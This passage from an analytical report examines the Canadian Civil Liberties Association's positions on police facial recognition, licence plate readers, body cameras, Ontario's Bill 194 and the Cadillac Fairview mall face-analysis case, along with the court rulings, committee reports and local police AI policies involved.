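They treated mass surveillance differently, arguing that no legal or technical framework could remove the danger of police scanning everyone in a public place to identify them. This part of their position amounts to a call for a permanent ban.

The CCLA had also supported a ban in July 2020, when it co-signed a letter from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group to Bill Blair, the public safety minister. The letter asked the government to ban facial recognition surveillance by federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which would have covered the RCMP but not city police. It also asked for public consultation and for clear laws on the use of facial recognition, which suggests that some uses would have remained legal under the ban.

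The moratorium could lead to wider use of facial recognition, because Parliament could meet all four of the CCLA's conditions with a law that allowed far more searches than police make now. McPhail and Audibert, who supported the moratorium, raised a related concern when the privacy commissioners drafted guidelines for police. They feared that advice on how to use the technology would displace the question of whether to use it at all. They cited a 2020 case in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. British forces then relied on the judgment to argue that better policies would make the technology lawful, and some kept using it.

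McPhail and Audibert still tried to improve the guidelines. The draft told police to consult lawyers about a complicated mix of statutes, common law and the Charter. Because legal advice is privileged, the public would never see it and forces could reach different conclusions. McPhail and Audibert wanted police to consult technical experts and community groups before any trial involving the public, and to report how they did so. They also wanted the guidelines to warn against partnerships in which shops supply police with their own watchlists. At a September 2021 meeting, participants responsible for policing generally thought the draft already went further than the law required.

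The CCLA had learned from its records requests that many police forces were waiting for the guidelines before buying the technology, which gives some support to its fear that the guidelines would encourage adoption. In May 2022 the privacy commissioners released the guidelines and called for a comprehensive legal framework, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario.

### The House ethics committee

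McPhail testified before the House of Commons ethics committee in March 2022. The CCLA argued that Canada had no adequate legal framework for facial recognition and that the risk of harm to individuals and society justified a moratorium until it had one. The committee agreed in its report of 4 October 2022, which called for a national pause on the technology, particularly its use by police.

Several of the committee's 19 recommendations responded directly to the Clearview affair. Government bodies would have to disclose the facial recognition and other algorithmic tools they acquire, including free trials, and could not buy unlawfully obtained personal information. The committee also wanted to ban mass surveillance and the collection of Canadians' images, online or in public, for facial recognition databases.

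The CCLA called the recommendations generally strong and objected mainly to two details. The committee had written that public policies on the technology "could" include advance notice, consultation with marginalized groups and independent oversight, and the association wanted "should". It also opposed a national security exception to the proposed duty to disclose bias, because discrimination is a particular risk at the border.

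The committee recommended a moratorium covering federal policing and Canadian industries, but the government did not impose it. The moratorium would have left out the city and provincial forces that do much of the country's policing.

### Bias, accuracy and anonymity

The CCLA argues that facial recognition works best on white men and worse on women, young people and people of colour, especially Black people. It also calls discrimination "inextricably tied" to current programs. The American standards agency's 2019 test of 189 algorithms found large racial gaps, but some of the most accurate programs for searching databases had no detectable racial gap in false matches. The results therefore support the CCLA's claim about unequal accuracy better than its claim that discrimination is inextricable. The best programs have improved since then, and they rarely miss a person when both pictures are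 clear and taken from the front.

Police often have much worse pictures than that, and not every force buys the best software. One source of unequal harm would remain even with better software. McPhail and Audibert point out that police arrest and charge Black and Indigenous people disproportionately, so these groups are overrepresented in mugshot databases. A group that makes up 10% of a city but 30% of its mugshots would receive 30% of the false matches, even if the software were equally accurate for every group.

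The association's deeper objection would apply even if facial recognition were perfectly accurate. People in a crowd are usually anonymous, and a reliable system would let police identify everyone at a protest afterwards from a single photograph. Faces are hard to hide or change, cameras are already widespread, and governments hold large collections of passport and driver's licence pictures. Better accuracy strengthens this objection because it makes the surveillance more useful to police and so more tempting. A moratorium based only on error rates would lose its justification as the software improved.

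### The police case and current practice

Police have a reasonable case for more limited searches, such as comparing a picture of an unknown suspect with mugshots. Detectives could always do this by hand, and software does it faster. Clearview also cited speed and accuracy in defending its own product. Police often say that publicity about their tools would compromise investigations. The CCLA replied that the public cannot trust police with such powers unless it knows that their tools are lawful. Police can easily justify keeping a particular investigation secret, but they can disclose that they own facial recognition software without revealing whom they are looking for.

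McPhail and Audibert denied that mugshot searches are uncontroversial and argued that police had just "gotten away with" them so far. Calgary's police force was the first in Canada to adopt facial recognition, in 2014. In 2026 the CCLA acknowledged that Ontario police use it in a limited way that does not let them identify just anyone in Canada.

Ontario's privacy commissioner issued guidance on police facial recognition mugshot programmes in January 2024. At the time, no court had decided whether such programmes were lawful or complied with the Charter, according to Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs*.

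### *R. v. Kawall*

A criminal appeal in Ontario has brought the courts closer to that question. A police officer photographed Keenan Kawall in a parking lot. The CCLA says the officer had no basis for suspecting an offence and wanted only to compile identifying information. About three weeks later, a low-quality video recorded two people committing an assault. Police identified one as a Mr. Siddiqui and connected the other with the man in the earlier photograph because he had "the same height and same hair" and had been seen with Siddiqui.

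Police then ran the photograph through facial recognition software, which returned 193 candidates. Someone compared the pictures by hand and chose Kawall, and police sent his name to the officer investigating the assault. After further investigation, police obtained a warrant to search Kawall's address for clothes like those the attacker had worn.

If each candidate was a different person, at least 192 of the 193 were wrong, so the identification depended heavily on the human comparison. Police had also decided earlier, without the software, that the man in the parking lot was the man in the video. If they had picked a photograph of the wrong man, even a perfect system would only have identified the man in the photograph.

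At trial, Kawall's lawyers argued that the officer had breached Ontario's carding regulation, which, with some exceptions, barred police from collecting identifying information without informed consent. They said this also breached section 8 of the Charter, and asked the judge to remove the photograph and the facial recognition results from the evidence that police had used to get the warrant. The judge agreed that the officer had broken the regulation but found no Charter breach. The judge concluded that Kawall had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the photograph because he was in a public place where several other cameras were recording him, and the officer had not taken the picture with facial recognition in mind.

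The CCLA intervened in the appeal to argue that the officer had engaged in "technological carding". It argued that police did not need to ask for Kawall's name because they could get it from a photograph later, and that the effect on him was the same. It distinguished this from general video surveillance or a photograph that happens to include a passer-by, because the officer had met Kawall face to face.

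The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *R. v. Bykovets* supports this argument. The court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, even though it looks meaningless on its own. Similarly, a photograph of a stranger may reveal little until police compare it with a database.

The difficulty is the trial judge's finding about the officer's purpose. If taking a picture breached section 8 merely because a search might follow, police could hardly photograph anyone in public. The court could avoid that result by treating the facial recognition search itself as the intrusion, or by limiting its ruling to photographs that police took unlawfully.

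On 27 February 2026, the province's associate chief justice allowed the CCLA to make the second of these arguments in *R. v. Kawall* (Fairburn, 2026). The Crown had objected that the trial was mainly about the taking of the photograph, but Fairburn found that the association was only adding a perspective on an existing issue. The CCLA could also address how the availability of facial recognition affects privacy in public.

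Fairburn refused to let the CCLA argue that the technology worsens bias and discrimination in policing. The case contained no evidence of this, Kawall had declined to pursue racial bias when the trial judge raised it, and the hearing was less than three weeks away. The CCLA could cite academic research but could not treat it as evidence, because nobody had tested it in court. The CCLA had 15 pages and 15 minutes to present its arguments.

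These limits were fair to the Crown, which would have had little time to answer a new claim about discrimination. The association had argued for years that facial recognition is biased, but because it was relying on someone else's case, it could not call a witness to explain how this system performed or whose faces were in the database. Neither side had challenged the technology's constitutionality, and Fairburn noted that the record could not support conclusive findings about it.

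The appeal was set for 17 March 2026, and three days later the CCLA announced that it had appeared in the case. The court had apparently not published a decision by early December. Ontario replaced the regulation in 2024 with another of the same name, so a ruling on what counts as collecting identifying information could still affect how police use their cameras.

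## Other automated and surveillance systems in policing, public services and shops

Toronto's police board approved rules for facial recognition and other artificial intelligence on 28 February 2022, years before *Kawall* reached the Court of Appeal, and amended them in January 2024. The board is a civilian body that sets policy for the police, while the chief runs the force.

Toronto Police Services Board staff consulted the CCLA on a draft of the board's *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*. They also consulted Ontario's privacy commissioner, its human rights commission and the Law Commission of Ontario, a legal research institute. The board then received more than 40 public submissions, according to the policy. The list of written submissions includes one from Clearview AI but none from the CCLA, so there is no public record of what the association asked for or which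 clauses it influenced.

### Toronto's five risk classes

The Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022) covers software that uses information about members of the public to help police identify or categorize people or make decisions about them. The chief must assess a new tool's risk before police seek money for it, buy it or accept it for free. The rule on free tools would have applied to the trial accounts that Clearview gave to officers. A new use of an existing tool also requires an assessment.

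| Risk class | What falls into it | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Mass surveillance; predicting who will offend; data from an illegal or unknown source; data from carding; no qualified human checking results before police act | Police may not adopt the tool |
| High | Facial recognition; tools that help identify people for arrest or questioning; tools that suggest where to send officers; systems nobody can fully explain | The board must approve it first; the chief monitors it for 24 months after full deployment and reports to the board twice |
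| Moderate | Tools whose mistakes staff may struggle to notice; tools trained on the force's own data | The board must approve it first; the chief monitors it for 12 months and reports once |
| Low | Tools that help with administrative decisions about the public, such as software that transcribes body camera audio | The chief tells the board and explains the rating |
| Minimal | Everything else, such as software that translates the police website | No report to the board |

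The policy's ban on mass surveillance matches the CCLA's position, and its ban on illegally sourced data would exclude Clearview. The CCLA wanted a moratorium on all police facial recognition, but the policy lets the board approve the technology as a high-risk tool.

The ban on illegal data also covers pictures that officers enter into a system. This seems to rule out a photograph like the one in *Kawall*, which an officer took in breach of Ontario's carding regulation. But the policy classifies tools rather than individual searches, so it may not stop an officer from running an unlawfully obtained picture through a system the board has already approved.

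The policy on predictive policing bars police from using software to estimate how likely a person or group is to offend, but it lets the board approve software that recommends where to send patrols. Forecasts about places have a well-known weakness, because police record more offences where they patrol more. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers spend twice as much time in one and record twice as many offences there. Software trained on those records will recommend sending even more officers to that district, and the next year's records will seem to confirm the forecast.

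The policy requires the chief to explain how police will reduce bias in the training data, but it doesn't specify when a forecast about a place becomes a forecast about people. For example, a prediction for one apartment building comes close to a prediction about its tenants.

The chief decides which risk class a tool belongs in, which resembles the self-assessment that the CCLA criticized in AIDA, but Toronto's version has more checks. The board can order an independent review, the police must publish a list of their high-, moderate- and low-risk tools, and residents can tell the board if they think the chief has rated a tool too low. If AI may have influenced a decision that leads to charges, police must tell the prosecutor. These checks depend on the chief recognizing that a product is AI, because a tool that isn't assessed won't reach the board or appear on the list.

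Toronto police were using facial recognition well before the board adopted the policy. The policy set a demanding standard for high- and moderate-risk tools already in use. The chief has to give the board a plan to pause them within three months, evaluate the harm and seek approval to continue. The amended policy set a December 2024 deadline for finding and assessing all the AI in use.

The policy applies only in Toronto, and a later board could weaken it. Other Ontario boards have adopted similar rules. London's policy draws on those of Toronto, York and Peel and requires an annual report on compliance and risk, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*. The public may see only a summary of that report because parts could be sensitive. Ontario has no provincial framework for police AI, so a resident's protection depends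 on which force is involved.

### Montréal's plate readers and body cameras

On 21 August 2026 Montréal's mayor, Soraya Martinez Ferrada, and its police chief announced a plan to restore trust in the police after allegations of misconduct. CP24's *Montreal to provide police with body cameras and new powers* (2026) reports that the plan would give officers body cameras and expand their powers to penalize unruly residents. In its response that day, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association said the city would also install automated licence plate readers in all its police cars. A few weeks earlier, the city had removed one such reader from a public road.

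A plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and checks it against a list, such as one of stolen vehicles. A match alerts the officer, who may stop the driver. The CCLA objected that misread plates had led to improper stops and even arrests. Tamir Israel called for binding rules and independent scrutiny to keep unreliable AI from drawing people into the criminal justice system.

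Police can prevent many of these mistakes with little effort by requiring officers to compare the plate with the alert before they stop anyone. This won't help if the list is out of date. It also doesn't address the records of cars that were not on the list, which can reveal where people drive if police keep them. Limiting how long police keep those records would help most drivers more than improving accuracy would.

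Body cameras are mainly meant to let the public check on the police, but the CCLA said they do little for accountability without independent rules on when officers must record, who controls the footage and how oversight bodies use it. It had pressed Toronto's police board for similar rules in 2020. By 2026 it was also concerned that Canadian forces were already testing live facial recognition on body cameras.

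These two concerns can conflict. A camera should record a whole encounter so that the officer can be held to account, but if software can search the footage for faces, every extra minute exposes more bystanders. A rule about when to record can't fully resolve this. If police were banned from searching footage for the faces of people who are not under investigation, the cameras would still be just as useful for reviewing an officer's conduct.

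The CCLA did not ask Montréal to give up either technology. It took a firmer position on street checks, in which police stop people and ask for identifying information. It cited researchers who had concluded that only a complete moratorium would deal adequately with racial profiling, and criticized the city for sending the issue to a commission instead. It also opposed new fines for insulting police officers, arguing that the Criminal Code already covers threats and that officers could use the fines against Black, Indigenous and Arab residents.

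The association had been more hopeful about Montréal in September 2020, when it supported a proposal by city councillor Rotrand to require public accountability for the surveillance technologies the city bought. That month, the CCLA said the city had made history on transparency and privacy. It has taken a harder line on aerial surveillance, telling Hamilton police in June 2023 to end their drone programme.

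Montréal's 2026 budget set aside $40 million over 10 years for body cameras and additional security cameras, provided Quebec approved the technology, according to The Link's *Montreal's $40 million investment in police cameras raises privacy concerns*. When Martinez Ferrada announced the plan in August, she said it still needed provincial action and a debate at city hall. These steps give the CCLA a chance to seek the rules it wants before the cameras are used.

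### Ontario's Bill 194

Ontario's government introduced Bill 194 in May 2024 to regulate AI in public services, and it became law that November. Its main AI provisions are in the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, which came into force in January 2025. The act defines an AI system and lets the government make regulations on accountability, risk management, transparency and technical standards for selected public bodies, according to the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026).

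The CCLA took part in the province's 2021 consultation on an AI framework but does not appear to have published a submission on Bill 194. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists no post about the bill. The privacy commissioner and the Law Commission led much of the criticism of the bill, and some of their arguments closely resembled the CCLA's case against AIDA.

AIDA set out duties in its text and left regulations to define which systems they applied to, but Bill 194 left even the duties to regulations. Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible, told the committee studying the bill that the government had designed it to be as "nimble and dynamic" as the technology and would keep consulting experts on the regulations. Chris Glover, an opposition member, later pointed out that the bill used the word "transparency" once and "regulation" 52 times. Both remarks are in the Legislative Assembly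 of Ontario's *JP054* (2024), the transcript of the first hearing.

Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, agreed with McCarthy that technical standards need to change with the technology, but she wanted the statute itself to require public-sector AI to be reliable, safe, transparent, accountable and respectful of privacy and human rights. She also wanted it to ban some uses outright, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by copying pictures indiscriminately, and predicting crime solely from a person's profile. Regulations could add to the list later. This is a better answer to the minister than opposing regulations altogether, because a legislature can prohibit social scoring without knowing what next year's software can do.

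Kosseim's other main concern was oversight. Her office's submission made 28 recommendations, but the part of the bill dealing with AI did not mention her office. Another part, which amended Ontario's public-sector privacy law, required institutions to report privacy breaches to her but let individuals complain to her office only if an institution had notified them of a breach. Someone who suspected that a public body was misusing their data, or who learned of a breach from a newspaper, could not use this new complaint process. After the bill passed, Kosseim said the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians (Singh, 2024, *Privacy Commissioner*).

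The bill was also unclear about police. Tessono, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Ontario Bill 194*, listed police service boards among the bodies the bill covered. But Nye Thomas of the Law Commission told the committee that the bill did not cover AI in criminal justice, where Thomas thought the risks were highest (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *JP055*, 2024). Both accounts can be true, because the statute's AI duties apply only to the bodies and uses that a regulation names. Thomas wanted a ban on live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as terrorism and kidnapping. The CCLA has taken a stricter position on mass surveillance, arguing that no legal framework could make it safe.

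The government filed its first two regulations under the act on 23 March 2026, 16 months after the bill became law. Neither deals with AI, as Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) pointed out. Since 1 July, one has required hospitals, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to assess their cyber security and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The other requires school boards to give written notice when they share a student's personal digital information with outside software. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page describes no other regulations.

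A school board that buys AI software to flag students who may be cheating must tell parents that the software's maker receives their children's information, but no regulation under the act requires the board to check whether the software flags some groups of students more often than others. Urosevic (2026) reports in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* that Christopher Parsons of the privacy commissioner's office called the act "no more than an empty shell" in April 2026.

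Parsons was right about the act, but Ontario has some rules on public-sector AI. A separate directive sets requirements for ministries and provincial agencies, though other public bodies can treat it as advice. Existing privacy law also applies, and the commissioner's office has used it in a decision about McMaster University's use of biometric software to supervise exams. The government used the act's flexibility to regulate cyber security, so its slowness on AI looks more like a choice of priorities than an unavoidable result of leaving the details to regulations.

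### Face analysis in shopping malls

In 2018 a shopper at Calgary's Chinook Centre saw what looked like codes for age and gender on a mall directory screen. The mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, had put cameras in its directories to estimate the number, age and gender of visitors. The software detected each face and converted it into a string of numbers. The main pilot ran for eight weeks and ended on 25 July 2018, according to the law firm Dentons.

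The CCLA objected to Cadillac Fairview's secrecy and commercial purpose. Brenda McPhail told reporters she was surprised that the company had not notified the people whose information it was collecting. The CCLA's *A quick win for privacy rights* (2018) claimed that the association's expertise, "leveraged by the media", had forced the company to drop the software. The dispute was a publicity campaign, not a lawsuit, although the paper's title calls it "CCLA vs Cadillac Fairview".

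The company stopped using the software after media reports and online posts about it, so publicity clearly mattered. However, the shopper's discovery started that publicity, and McPhail's comments were only part of the coverage. The CCLA probably helped turn a local story into a national one about privacy, but its claim to have forced the company to stop is too strong. It described the result more carefully, noting that the company had only suspended the software and that other malls might be using something similar.

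Cadillac Fairview said that people had wrongly described the software as facial recognition. The objection had some merit, because the software was designed to estimate age and gender rather than identify people. But a company can collect sensitive information about a face without trying to identify the person, and the legal question was whether Cadillac Fairview needed consent.

The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners found in October 2020 that Cadillac Fairview had broken privacy law by collecting more than five million images at 12 malls without shoppers' knowledge or consent, according to CTV News' *Privacy investigation finds 5 million shoppers' images collected at malls across Canada*. The number of shoppers may be lower, since a camera could capture the same person more than once. The software did not keep the images. The resulting data stayed on a server belonging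 to MappedIn, a mapping company, and Cadillac Fairview never received or used it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *BC court won't certify class action*.

The commissioners took no further action because the company had already disabled the software and deleted the data. They recommended that it obtain express consent before using such technology again, but the company disputed their findings and refused to promise this, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia. The CCLA got the software switched off and a finding that supported its objection, but no binding commitment about future use.

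A group of plaintiffs sought compensation instead, filing a proposed class action in November 2020 that claimed invasion of privacy, negligence and unjust enrichment, among other things. The British Columbia Supreme Court refused to certify it in 2025, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 21 August 2026 (Mach, 2026, in *BCCA*). The plaintiffs had failed to show that there was an identifiable class of at least two people, that their claims raised common issues, or that a class action was the best way to resolve them.

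The proposed class was everyone who had looked at one of the directories during the pilot. The trial court found no proof that even two people could identify themselves as members, and few shoppers would remember consulting a mall map years earlier. The plaintiffs also could not prove that the cameras had recorded any facial images. Deleting the data protected shoppers from further misuse but also made it harder for them to show that the software had scanned them.

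Justice Andrew Mayer wrote for the appeal court that it was "not apparent that any damage has been occasioned" by the company's conduct. The ruling concerned whether the case could proceed as a class action, so it did not overturn the commissioners' findings. It supports the CCLA's argument about AIDA that a law based on measurable harm would miss much of what is wrong with secret face scanning. A similar lawsuit in Quebec is on hold. For now, a company that repeats this conduct faces a greater risk from a regulator, or from another shopper noticing, than from a class action in British Columbia.

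In June 2021, the CCLA also told the Liberal Party of Canada to stop using facial recognition to check the identity of people voting in contests to choose its candidates.
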